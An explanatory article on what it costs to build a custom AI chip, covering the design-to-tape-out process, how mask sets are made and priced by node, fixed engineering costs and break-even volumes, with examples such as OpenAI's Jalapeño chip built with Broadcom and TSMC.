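# Mask sets, shared prototype wafers and design cycles: what it costs to build a custom AI chip, and who can

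## From a chip design to chips in volume

A custom AI chip is an integrated circuit that a company commissions for its own machine-learning work instead of buying an off-the-shelf processor. Engineers call this an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC. Google has designed its own, called Tensor Processing Units, for years, and Meta and OpenAI now have theirs. After a long design phase, a factory needs a set of patterned plates, called masks, before it can print the first chip. By then the company has spent a large sum, which is the same whether it makes a hundred chips or a million.

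### What makes an AI chip custom

The usual alternative to a custom chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell to anyone who can pay. A GPU can run many kinds of program, which takes extra silicon and power. A designer who knows that a chip will mostly run transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can leave out circuits that transformers never use. All About Circuits says this is why such a chip keeps more of its hardware busy. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, makes a similar case in The National CIO Review's *Broadcom Details AI Backlog Growth and System-Level AI Delivery*. He says a custom chip can do in hardware what a GPU has to do in software, though he has a commercial interest in the claim because Broadcom develops custom chips for large customers.

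A custom chip can be designed for a wide range of models. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one), but OpenAI (2026) describes it as flexible enough for all large language models. The number of customers matters more for cost than flexibility. Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of another company that develops chips to order, separates standard products, which Marvell sells unchanged to many customers, from products that it tailors to one. Nvidia can spread the cost of a design over all its customers, while a custom chip usually has one customer, whose own orders have to justify the whole expense.

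Companies accept this for reasons beyond efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists securing more computing capacity, lowering costs and depending less on Nvidia.

### Layers, masks and nodes

A chip is a stack of very thin layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the layers above them are metal wiring. A low-cost mobile chip has about 10 layers of metal and a high-performance AI processor has about 19, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

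The factory builds the stack one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, develops it, and then etches or deposits material wherever the pattern has left the surface bare. The pattern comes from a mask (also called a photomask or reticle), a plate of quartz or glass that lets light through in some places and blocks it in others. The most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and their masks reflect the light instead of transmitting it. Every patterned layer needs at least one mask of its own, and together these masks make up the mask set. A mask set fits only one design, so changing the design makes some or all of the masks useless.

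A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a size in nanometres, such as 28nm or 3nm, though the number long ago stopped matching any real dimension of the transistor. Smaller nodes fit more transistors into the same area but require finer, more expensive masks. Most designs now in volume production are at 32nm and above, according to Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report of a large American mask maker. Data-centre AI chips are the exception. Jalapeño uses a 3nm process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and Marvell has finished several 5nm designs, is working on 3nm ones and is developing a 2nm platform.

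Masks also limit the size of a chip. The standard plate is 6 inches (about 152 mm) square, and the printing machine shrinks the pattern's width and height fourfold on the wafer. One exposure can print at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which is called the reticle limit. The pattern for that area already takes up 104 by 132 mm of the plate. Nellis reports in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* that Nvidia, Google and others design chips right up to this limit. ASML is the Dutch company that makes the printing machines.

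The limit is about to get tighter for anyone who moves to ASML's newest machines, called High-NA. They print finer features but shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction. That halves the field to 26 by 16.5 mm, so a bigger chip needs two exposures that join up exactly (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). To solve this, ASML and TSMC announced a plan in September 2026 for larger, 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Until then, a designer who wants more silicon than one exposure allows can place several dies (the pieces cut from a wafer) side by side or on top of each other in one package.

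### From idea to tape-out

The designers first decide what the chip is for and set targets for its speed, power use and size. The architects then divide it into blocks, decide how much memory each block gets and how data moves between them, and simulate the design to find bottlenecks.

In logic design, engineers turn the block diagram into code. They write in a hardware description language, usually SystemVerilog, and specify what every part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of a typical large chip is custom logic. The rest comes from earlier projects or from suppliers such as Arm and Synopsys, which license ready-made components like processors and memory controllers.

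The team then has to check that the code is right, which takes more labour than anything else. This verification takes up to 70% of the total effort on some projects, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers run the design in simulation against millions of randomly generated inputs. For the most critical parts, they use software that proves mathematically that a given error cannot occur. The effort is worthwhile because a mistake that could be fixed by editing the code can require new masks and several months to fix once it is in silicon. Meanwhile, the software team starts work using an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips that imitates the design at perhaps 50 MHz. That is much slower than the finished chip, but about a thousand times faster than simulating the code on an ordinary computer.

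Once the code is frozen, physical layout begins. Software translates the code into logic gates, gives each gate a position and draws the wires between them. The gates come from a library that belongs to the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. The foundry also sets the rules for how thin and how close together the wires may be, which can fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages. A layout is therefore specific to one foundry's process, and moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work.

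When the layout passes its final checks, the designers send the file to the foundry. This step is called the tape-out because the file used to be sent on magnetic tape. News reports often use the term more broadly. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025) about a chip for Meta, a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, with no guarantee of success. That time must also include making the masks and the first chips, since sending a file doesn't take months.

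### From tape-out to volume

Before anyone makes a mask, software distorts the patterns to cancel out the blurring that light causes at such small sizes. The mask shop then writes each pattern onto a blank plate, etches it, inspects it for defects and repairs what it can. Most Photronics orders ship within one day to three weeks, though some masks take two to three months. Customers sometimes want the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the data, presumably so that the foundry can start on the lower layers while the mask shop is still writing the plates for the upper ones.

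Wafer processing is slower. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one place and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another. The figures may differ because customers can pay for "hot lots", which are processed ahead of other wafers and save several weeks. The finished wafer is cut into dies, and each die goes into a package that protects it and connects it to other components. The package for a data-centre AI chip is complex. Jalapeño's appears to hold a large compute die, six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a smaller die for input and output, judging by the photographs examined in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026).

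Engineers then switch on the first version of the silicon, called A0, in a stage known as bring-up. Sometimes A0 doesn't boot at all. More often it works but has faults, and it rarely goes into production unchanged. Firmware changes can work around some of the faults. The rest need a respin, a corrected version of the chip that requires remaking some or all of the masks.

Once a version works, it goes through qualification, where engineers test whether it will last by running chips hotter than normal to find the ones that would fail early. This takes 72 to 168 hours on average, and up to 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft. The foundry then raises output, and testers sort the chips by speed and switch off faulty sections so that a partly defective die can still be sold. Nvidia, for example, almost never sells a GPU with every section working.

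Even a single block of a chip can take about a year to prove in silicon after tape-out. The Taiwanese company Global Unichip (GUC) taped out a 3nm memory-interface block in the first quarter of 2025 and counted it as proven in silicon a year later, according to GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026).

### Who does the work

Almost no company does all of this itself. A firm that wants its own AI chip typically designs the architecture and hires a design-service company to turn it into something a foundry can make. Broadcom, Marvell and TSMC's Global UniChip Corp (GUC) all do this work. GUC can start from a customer's specification and handle layout, packaging, testing and reliability, through to delivery of the finished chips.

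| Step | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The customer |
| Logic design and verification | The customer, the design-service company or both |
| Physical layout | The design-service company, or the customer if it has the staff |
| Mask making | The foundry's own mask shop, or an independent one such as Photronics |
| Wafer processing | The foundry |
| Packaging | The foundry or a specialist packaging house |
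| Bring-up and qualification | The customer and the design-service company |
| Volume production | The foundry, often with the design-service company managing the orders |

OpenAI designed the architecture of the Jalapeño chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, TSMC manufactures the chip, and Celestica contributes boards and racks. Broadcom is also the design partner for Meta's latest chip, and TSMC is the manufacturer (Curry, 2026, *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting*).

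OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest cycle ever for a chip of its class. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whom OpenAI invited into its labs, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024. The figures can both be right because they start from different points, but a company has to pay its engineers for the whole 16 months. Both are shorter than the 1.5 to 2 years that Tom's Hardware considers normal. This may be partly because Broadcom reuses a lot of its own logic from one customer's chip to the next, which a newcomer working alone could not do.

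Foundries also share the files that describe a new process with some customers earlier than others. A few anchor customers, such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, get them three years or more before production. Ordinary customers get them later, and universities may get a partial set many years after the process has matured.

### Fixed cost and cost per chip

All spending up to the first working chip is a fixed cost, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost. It covers salaries, design software, licences for ready-made blocks, masks and test wafers. For a large new chip, Wong and colleagues give figures of hundreds of millions of dollars for the design and tens of millions for a single advanced mask set. The cost per chip covers its share of a processed wafer, its memory, its package and its testing. This spending rises in proportion to the number of chips made, while NRE stays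 the same.

Design-service companies bill NRE and finished chips separately, so both appear in their accounts. In December 2025, NRE made up 25% of GUC's sales and finished chips 74%. Those shares combine many customers at different stages, so they are a poor guide to the split for any one chip. Marvell warns investors that customers may refuse to pay NRE, or may pay less than the work costs. The contract determines whether the design company or its customer loses money if a chip never sells.

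### Data-centre chips and edge chips

The term "AI chip" covers two very different products. Data-centre accelerators sit in racks with thousands of others and train or run large models. Edge chips run small models inside cameras, phones or cars.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Jalapeño's compute die measures about 840 mm², which nearly fills the reticle. An edge chip might be 50 mm². Based on geometry alone, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the larger size or 1,300 of the smaller. A speck of dust that ruins one die therefore wastes about a sixtieth of the wafer if the die is large, but less than a thousandth if it is small. The large die also takes up a whole mask, whereas a small one leaves room for copies of itself or for other customers' designs, which makes shared prototype runs, or shuttles, possible.

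An edge chip can often use an older node with fewer layers and cheaper masks, but it sells at a low price, so its maker has to sell a great many to recover the fixed cost. A data-centre accelerator costs far more to develop, but each unit is also worth far more, and a buyer that fills whole data centres may need enough of them to cover the development cost through its own orders.

For both products, the money is spent before anyone knows whether the chip works. How much money and how many months does it take to get a first working chip, and who can spend that much?

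## What a mask set costs and why

A mask set costs one to two million dollars at 28nm and about ten million at 7nm. At 3nm, the node of OpenAI's Jalapeño, estimates run from $20 million to about $40 million. No price list exists to check these figures against. Most masks come from chipmakers' own mask shops (Sean, 2026, *Photomask, Explained (2026)*), and an independent maker like Photronics negotiates its prices with each customer. The reasons the price rises so steeply are easier to establish than the exact amounts.

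### Making a single mask

The work starts with the design file, which shows the shapes the designer wants on the wafer. Those shapes can't go onto the mask as they are. On fine layers they are smaller than the wavelength of the light (193 nm in the best non-EUV machines), so corners print round and lines print too short. In optical proximity correction, software adjusts the shapes to cancel this blurring. It also adds assist features, tiny bars that are too small to print but help nearby lines print cleanly.

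A more demanding method, inverse lithography, calculates backwards from the image wanted on the wafer to a mask that would produce it. The resulting shapes are often curved, and curves take a lot of data to describe. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) calls the size of the resulting data files a key challenge for the industry.

Engineers then simulate the corrected pattern, look for places where it would still print badly, and correct it again. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference chip, allows two to three months from the start of data preparation to finished masks at the most advanced nodes. Photronics earns a significant part of its revenue from orders that ship within three weeks. That time is presumably shorter because it is counted from when the customer's data arrives and many of the orders are for older nodes. *ZettaLith* also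 points out that a chip made of one small block, copied many times, needs far less correction, which is a selling point of its design. This should help AI chips in general, since they consist largely of identical arithmetic units.

The plate begins as a blank, a flat piece of quartz with a thin film of chrome and a coating of resist that reacts to electrons. An electron-beam writer slowly draws the pattern into the resist. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) gives an average of 8.64 hours per mask for machines that draw the pattern one simple shape at a time. A year later, TMCnet (2020) reported an average of 12.14 hours for the newer multi-beam writers, which draw with many beams at once. The newer machines' average is probably higher because mask shops give them the densest patterns, which would take even longer on the older machines.

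After writing the pattern, the shop develops the resist, etches the chrome and strips off the remaining resist. Most of what follows is checking and cleaning. Baas's *Photomasks*, lecture slides from the University of California, Davis, divides the process into twelve steps, seven of which are measuring, cleaning, inspecting or repairing. Near the end, the shop mounts a pellicle, a thin transparent membrane that keeps dust off the pattern. The shop takes this care because one mask prints thousands of wafers, and any flaw in the mask appears on every one.

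Some plates still end up as scrap. Fujimura and Willis found that about 94% of all masks were good but only 74% of EUV masks were, so a shop had to make about 1.35 EUV plates for each one it could deliver. In the next year's survey, the EUV figure was 91%, which lowers the number of plates needed to 1.1.

The writing machine is slow and costs tens of millions of dollars, but it accounts for only a small part of the price of an EUV mask, which seems to be several hundred thousand dollars. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist on the expert panel in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, calculates that a $20 million tool, written off over five years, adds $500 an hour. At that rate, 12 hours of writing costs $6,000. An anonymous contributor to Bloch's *Masks for photo-lithography*, a forum thread from 2023, makes much the same calculation for a $40 million machine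 and arrives at $10,000 for ten hours. Most of the price must come from other things, such as the blank, the inspection, the engineers who prepare the data, and the seller's profit.

Mask writing nevertheless ranked as the top priority for leading-edge investment in a survey of industry figures by the eBeam Initiative (2025), a trade group, followed by inspection and repair and then optical correction. The two findings are compatible, because a shortage of mask writers delays every order even if an hour of writing is cheap. Christopher Progler of Photronics told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that many of the company's customers now worry more about delivery time than cost.

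### More masks, and more expensive ones

Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, an open-source model of chip costs, treat the mask bill as a simple sum over the layers. For a design that has the whole mask set to itself:

mask-set cost = cost of mask 1 + cost of mask 2 + … + cost of mask *n*

So the bill can rise because there are more masks or because each mask costs more. Both have happened.

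In 2000, the trade magazine Yield Management Solutions reported that a set for the 180nm node had 21 masks. By 2022, a leading-edge chip had more than 60 patterned layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. Some of the growth comes from extra wiring layers and some from more complicated transistors.

The rest comes from multi-patterning, which uses several masks for one layer of the chip. A 193 nm machine can't print lines much closer together than about 80 nm in a single exposure, so software splits closer lines between two masks, one printing every other line and the other filling in the gaps. Still finer layers need three or even four masks. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, told the panel in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips needed over 100 masks before EUV arrived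 at around the 7 nm node.

According to *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018), EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, and one EUV exposure replaces three or more of the older kind. Fewer masks are therefore needed, but each EUV mask is far more expensive. *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design* (Rojas, 2026) gives a price of $300,000 to $500,000, while a contributor to Bloch's thread puts an ordinary optical mask at under $150,000. Three optical masks at that ceiling would cost $450,000, about as much as the one EUV mask that replaces them, so EUV may save nothing on masks. Jones also didn't expect EUV to lower costs at first. Its main attractions were better accuracy and shorter production times, since every exposure adds about a day and a half to wafer processing.

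An EUV mask costs so much because it has to be a mirror. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the blank carries a stack of 40 to 50 alternating molybdenum-silicon layers that reflects it, with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. *Future-Proofing Photomask Quality for 3nm and Beyond* puts the absorber's thickness at about 60 nm. The light arrives at an angle of six degrees, so an absorber this thick distorts the image, and the correction software also has to allow for that. Much smaller defects matter than on an optical mask, including ones buried inside the mirror. The best tools for finding them use EUV light themselves and can't be used for any other kind of mask. Progler says each inspection is expensive because the cost of these tools is spread over few EUV masks.

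Masks continue to cost money after delivery. The pellicle on an optical mask lasts a long time, but an EUV pellicle may need replacing about once a week, with a new inspection each time. Light also passes through an EUV pellicle twice, so one that transmits 90% loses nearly 20% of the light. The memory maker Micron does without them. Ezequiel Russell, its head of mask technology, told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that Micron therefore cleans its masks more often and buys duplicates to keep the printing machines running during cleaning. Micron can tolerate some dust because memory chips contain spare sections. Levinson thinks the maker of an 800 mm² GPU would probably want the pellicle, and the same should be true for an AI accelerator of that size. These running costs hardly matter to a company that orders a few hundred wafers, but they add up for one that prints the same design for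 years.

The number of EUV layers is also growing. TSMC's 5nm process has up to 14 layers and its 3nm process has more, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer*. For Samsung, Sean cites a report of 20 layers at 3nm and plans for a number in the high twenties at 2nm.

Multi-patterning may already have returned as well, this time with EUV masks. SemiAnalysis reports one EUV multi-patterning step in TSMC's 5nm process and several at 3nm. Russell said in 2025 that, to his knowledge, every EUV process in volume production still used one mask per layer, but he works for a memory company, so SemiAnalysis could well be right about TSMC. Russell, Fujimura and Progler all expected chipmakers to adopt EUV multi-patterning eventually, while Levinson thought it was not yet clear how well it would work with the more complex layouts designers want. Each layer that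 uses it needs another mask, which costs several hundred thousand dollars.

ASML's High-NA machines will create a similar problem for big chips until the planned 12-inch masks arrive. A die that fills the full field will need two masks for each High-NA layer, and Fujimura warned the Semiconductor Engineering panel that the time a mask shop needs to write a full plate twice could become an issue.

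Finer patterns make a mask more expensive even when nothing else changes. Yield Management Solutions put the average 180nm mask at $19,000 and the average 130nm mask at $44,000, which is 2.3 times as much for features about 30% smaller. Russell describes the same effect in optical masks today, where tighter specifications lead to more rejected plates and more repairs, and require better writing machines, even if the materials stay the same.

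However, not every mask in a set has to be this good. At $19,000 each, 21 masks would cost about $400,000, but the magazine's figure for the whole 180nm set is only $150,000 to $200,000. Probably only the densest layers needed masks of the finest grade. Likewise, the upper wiring layers of a 3nm chip are much coarser than its transistors and can use cheap optical masks.

### Estimates by node

The most useful series is in Jones's 2020 presentation *Economics in the 3D Era*, which is based on the cost model of the consultancy IC Knowledge. Baas's slides include another, which Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, gave in November 2016.

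| Node | Cost of a mask set | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250nm | $43,000 | 2020 | Jones |
| 180nm | $150,000–200,000 | 2000 | Yield Management Solutions |
| 90nm | $165,000 | 2020 | Jones |
| 90nm to 45nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
| 28nm | $2 million | 2016 | Papermaster, in Baas |
| 28nm | $1.2 million | 2020 | Jones |
| 28nm | over $1 million | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
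| 14/16nm | $4 million | 2016 | Papermaster, in Baas |
| 7nm | $8–10 million | 2016 | Papermaster, in Baas |
| 7nm | $10.5 million | 2020 | Jones |
| 7nm | over $10 million | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
| 4nm | well over $10 million | 2023 | Anonymous post in Bloch |
| 3nm | towards $40 million | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
| 3nm | $20–30 million | 2026 | Rojas |

By Jones's figures, a 7nm mask set costs nearly 250 times as much as a 250nm set. Most of the dollar increase is recent, with the step from 28nm to 7nm alone adding more than $9 million.

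The 7nm figures are the most trustworthy of the advanced ones because a large buyer and a cost modeller, who presumably worked from different information, gave estimates within about $2 million of each other. Papermaster, however, was speaking before 7nm chips were in volume production. SemiAnalysis's agreement with Jones adds less support than it seems to, because its article uses a chart from IC Knowledge.

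The evidence for 3nm is much weaker. SemiAnalysis was forecasting in mid-2022, when the process was about to enter production. Rojas is more recent and more specific, giving a set of 60 to 100 masks, but credits the pricing data only to unnamed "suppliers and ERP vendors" (ERP is business-management software), so it is unclear what the figure includes or which foundry it applies to.

Adding up the masks gives a rough check. Suppose a 3nm set has 20 EUV masks, as Samsung's reportedly does. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, they cost $6–10 million. The other 40 to 80 masks, at no more than $150,000 each, add at most $6–12 million. The total is $12–22 million, which just reaches the bottom of Rojas's range. A $40 million set would need more than 50 EUV masks at the top price, even with 80 optical masks. The unit prices are uncertain, since they come from Rojas and from an anonymous post. Still,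 $20–30 million looks like a better guess for 3nm today than $40 million, and it fits the "tens of millions" that Wong and colleagues give for an advanced set.

There doesn't seem to be any well-sourced public figure for a 2nm mask set. If Samsung goes from 20 EUV masks to 28, the extra eight would add $2.4–4 million at the same unit prices. That would put a 2nm set at around $22–34 million if nothing else changed, but masks for a new process tend to cost more at first, so early customers may well pay more.

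### Why the estimates disagree

When Laurent Bloch asked the forum for mask prices, the first contributor to reply asked whether Bloch meant the cost of the physical plates or the "all-up" cost, which includes all the preparation. The contributor explained that a mask shop may need only a few days to make, inspect and correct a plate, while the preparation takes weeks or months of well-paid people's time.

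This choice can change the answer severalfold. One contributor to the thread guessed that physically producing a mask costs about $20,000 for an optical mask and $100,000 for an EUV mask. Another suggested under $150,000 and over $300,000, without specifying what that covered. For a set of 60 optical and 20 EUV masks, the first contributor's guesses add up to $3.2 million and the second's thresholds to $15 million. Both contributors are anonymous and neither shows an invoice, so this is poor evidence for either total, but it does show that people can mean very different things by "the cost of a mask set".

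The price a foundry charges for a mask set also differs from the cost of producing it. Jones's numbers come from a model of manufacturing costs, whereas Papermaster speaks for a company that buys from foundries, so the company's 28nm figure of $2 million may include the foundry's profit. That figure is also four years older than Jones's $1.2 million, and there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from profit and how much from age. The customer's size also matters. One contributor to the thread, who works with large chip designers, thought the published prices looked high but did not know what a company ordering a single set would pay.

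Chips made on the same process can need different numbers of masks. A high-performance AI processor has about nine more metal layers than a cheap mobile chip. Each extra layer needs a mask for the wires and usually another for the vertical connections to the layer below, so the AI chip might need 18 more masks. At $150,000 each, they would cost $2.7 million, but the real figure is probably lower because masks for the coarse upper layers cost less.

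Mask sets also get much cheaper as a process ages. Jones's price for a 90nm set in 2020 is about what a much coarser 180nm set cost in 2000. Prices fall because mask shops learn to make fewer bad plates and finish paying for their machines.

That discount may not last for old nodes. Levinson says many shops still use tools they paid off decades ago, and these tools are now reaching the end of their lives. With a new tool at $500 an hour, five hours of writing would add $2,500. Rojas puts masks for mature nodes at $10,000 to $50,000, so this would raise the lowest price by a quarter.

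It is less clear whether EUV masks will get cheaper with age. The rise in the share of good plates from 74% to 91% must have helped reduce their cost. But Levinson doesn't expect the cost gap between optical and EUV masks to close quickly, because mask makers are moving to new absorber materials that make the plates more complicated.

### Mask sets and "design cost"

Much larger numbers are often quoted alongside these. The best known is an estimate by the consultancy IBS that a 2nm chip costs $725 million to develop. It covers the whole development, not just the masks, and assumes an unusual customer. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that IBS had in mind a sizable chip from a company with no existing designs to build on. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says the figure probably covers a whole platform with several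 chips. A $30 million mask set would be about 4% of the $725 million.

Fortune (2026) reports that an advanced AI chip can cost more than $500 million before the first unit ships. The article is about Normal Computing, which sells software to make chip design cheaper and so has reason to emphasise the expense. The figure is believable for a large company's flagship product, but it is a poor guide to the minimum cost. SemiAnalysis rejects the popular charts of design costs and says it has worked with several start-ups that made 7nm chips for $50–75 million each, including all software, design and tape-out costs.

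A $10 million mask set would be 13 to 20% of a budget like that. Masks therefore take a larger share of a small company's budget, though they are never the main expense, which according to SemiAnalysis is verification and validation. A small team can save on design by licensing ready-made blocks, repeating a simple circuit many times and leaving out features, but the foundry still needs a mask for every layer.

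This is probably why people in the industry give different answers about how much masks matter. Glen Scheid of Micron told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that masks are rarely the only reason for deciding against something. On the publication's earlier panel, Fujimura said that companies seeking venture capital for a new AI chip wouldn't start at an EUV node, but would first prove the design on a cheaper process.

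## How many chips it takes to repay the fixed cost

A company that designs its own AI chip pays the fixed cost once and recovers it by spending less on chips than it would have spent on GPUs. The number of chips needed to break even depends on what the fixed cost includes and how much each chip saves.

### What the money pays for

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) priced most of the parts separately for small data-centre chips, using 2016 prices. It gives no separate figure for verification and only a small one for software, so those two rows in the table come from IBS's $725 million estimate for a 2nm chip, as reported by TechSpot.

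| Part | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Architecture, logic design, layout, circuit boards | $95,000–115,000 a year per engineer, plus 65% for benefits and supplies |
| Verification | Finding errors before tape-out | $154 million (IBS, 2nm) |
| Software | Programs that the chip needs to be useful | $314 million (IBS, 2nm) |
| Licensed blocks | Ready-made circuits from other firms | $875,000 for a memory controller and its interface at 16nm |
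| Design tools | Software licences | $4,000 a month per engineer for logic design, $20,000 for layout |
| Masks | One full set | $5.7 million at 16nm |
| Packaging | Design and tooling for a simple package | $105,000 |

The layout software costs more than the engineer who uses it, whose pay and benefits come to about $13,000 a month. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply the design software for every advanced chip, according to SemiAnalysis, so buyers have few alternatives if they want a lower price.

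Licensed blocks can also cost far more than the table shows. ETNews' *A single IP of 10 nanometers exceeds KRW 8 billion* puts one 10nm block at more than $6.7 million at the article's exchange rate. The most expensive block on Khazraee and colleagues' 16nm list was $775,000.

Masks are two thirds of the $8.6 million fixed cost of Khazraee and colleagues' 16nm deep-learning chip, but they can only be a few percent of the IBS estimate, in which software and verification together are about 65%. Khazraee and colleagues' chip is a modest accelerator for one known job, and they allow 30 engineer-months for its logic design and six for the cloud software. IBS assumed a large chip designed from scratch.

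### The IBS estimates

IBS's design cost figures rise steeply from node to node. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* lists them as about $40 million at 28nm, $217 million at 7nm, $416 million at 5nm and $590 million at 3nm. The $725 million for 2nm belongs to the same series. ETNews adds that these are maximum costs and that actual spending may differ, but people often leave this out when they quote the figures.

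IBS has also lowered its estimates. In 2018 it put a 5nm chip at $542.2 million, according to ALLPCB, 30% more than the $416 million in the later series. Its 28nm figure fell from $51.3 million to about $40 million. Some of the drop may be a real fall in cost, since engineers get better at a process and have more past work to reuse.

Lean projects cost much less. The start-ups described by SemiAnalysis spent $50–75 million on a 7nm chip, between a quarter and a third of IBS's figure. An article carried by Design & Reuse in 2014 also criticized high estimates, contrasting projections of up to $300 million for a leading-edge chip with real costs of $20–50 million, provided that the designers had plenty of blocks to reuse.

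Semico, another research firm, forecast a much lower average design cost of $12.2 million by 2027 for its most complex class of chip, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance (2023). That average covers all nodes, and most designs use old ones, so it doesn't contradict a high figure for 3nm.

People have also long meant different things by the cost of a chip. In Design & Reuse's *Design costs for complex chip architectures reaching $100 million*, Gene Frantz of Texas Instruments says the usual figure of $20 million covered only the chip design, and the total was about $100 million with user guides, customer support and everything else included.

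For a single 7nm accelerator, the start-ups' $50–75 million is a better guide than the IBS figure because it comes from actual projects. However, SemiAnalysis doesn't name them, and the figure may exclude start-ups that ran out of money.

### Break-even volume

The basic calculation is a single division:

break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

The saving per custom chip is the cost of buying and running hardware that does the same work, minus the cost of making and running the chip. If a GPU costs $25,000 to buy and run, and a custom chip that does 40% as much work costs $5,000 to make and run, each custom chip replaces $10,000 worth of GPU and saves $5,000.

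If each chip saves $5,000, it takes 7,000 chips to repay a fixed cost of $35 million and 100,000 to repay $500 million. The $5,000 is illustrative, since companies don't publish what their chips save them. If each chip saved only $1,000, the numbers would rise to 35,000 and 500,000.

The saving is harder to predict than the fixed cost. It shrinks if Nvidia cuts its prices or releases a better GPU before the custom chip is ready. A chip that sits idle saves nothing, and one that lacks good software may do less work than its designers planned. The company also has to pay the fixed cost a year or more before the savings begin.

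A firm that sells chips uses the same formula but replaces the saving per chip with its profit per chip before fixed costs. Break-even volumes get very large for cheap chips. CDRinfo reports a Semico estimate that a 20nm chip selling for $20 has to ship 9.2 million units to break even, or more than $180 million in sales.

### The mask set's share of each chip

Masks alone can make a small production run uneconomic. Jones puts the cost of a 7nm mask set at $10.5 million. A 300 mm wafer holds about 63 whole dies of 815 mm², a large size for an AI chip, so 100 wafers produce at most 6,300. Spread over that many dies, the masks add roughly $1,670 to the cost of each.

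The silicon costs far less per die than the masks. *Chiplet Cloud* (Peng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) assumes a price of $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, which works out to about $160 per die. At the defect rate used in the paper, only about half of such large dies would be flawless. That would double both costs per good die, bringing the mask cost to around $3,300. Selling partly defective dies would lower these costs.

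The mask cost per die is higher at 3nm, where a $20–30 million set adds about $3,200–4,800 to each of 6,300 dies. IBS estimates that a 3nm wafer costs about $20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. That is a little over $300 per die.

Edge chips sell in much higher volumes but also face much more pressure on price. Spread over a million chips, the 7nm mask set costs $10.50 per chip, which may exceed the chip's selling price. A million chips at 50 mm² each take fewer than 800 wafers. The maker would have to sell 10.5 million chips to get the mask cost down to $1 per chip.

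Jones compares the cost per wafer when a mask set makes only 100 wafers with the cost when it makes 100,000. Each wafer in the smaller run costs 1.4 times as much at 250nm, 2 times at 90nm, 5 times at 28nm and 18 times at 7nm. These ratios leave out design costs, so the real disadvantage for small customers is bigger.

These figures depend on a low wafer cost. The 7nm ratio implies about $6,000 per wafer before masks, which is the cost of manufacturing a wafer, not the price a foundry charges. If a wafer cost $10,000 and the mask cost stayed the same, the ratio would be about 11.

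### When ordinary processors keep improving

The simple formula treats the saving as fixed. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, built a model in which the alternative gets better every year. A buyer can have one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of ordinary processors, replacing each after four years. The specialised chip starts out faster but never improves. It pays if it does more work over the whole period:

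speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

The speed-up is how many times faster the specialised chip is at the start. If ordinary processors improve by a fraction λ each year, *r* is ln(1 + λ). *T* is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with ordinary ones:

T = 4 × ($50 + $30 million ÷ N) ÷ $100

*N* is the number of specialised chips made. Either kind of chip costs $50 to produce. Each specialised chip also costs $30 million divided by *N*, its share of the fixed cost that Thompson and Spanuth give for a chip on an older node. An ordinary processor costs $100 in total because its fixed costs, spread over many customers, add about $50.

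The number of chips it takes to repay the fixed cost depends heavily on how fast processors improve. US price statistics show that processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year in 2000–2004, but only 8% a year in 2008–2013.

| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

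This explains well why so few companies built specialised chips in the early 2000s, but it is a much weaker guide to exact volumes. The break-even only holds if processors stay in use for *T*, which is 17 years with 81,000 chips and 82 years with 15,000. No data centre will keep a processor that long.

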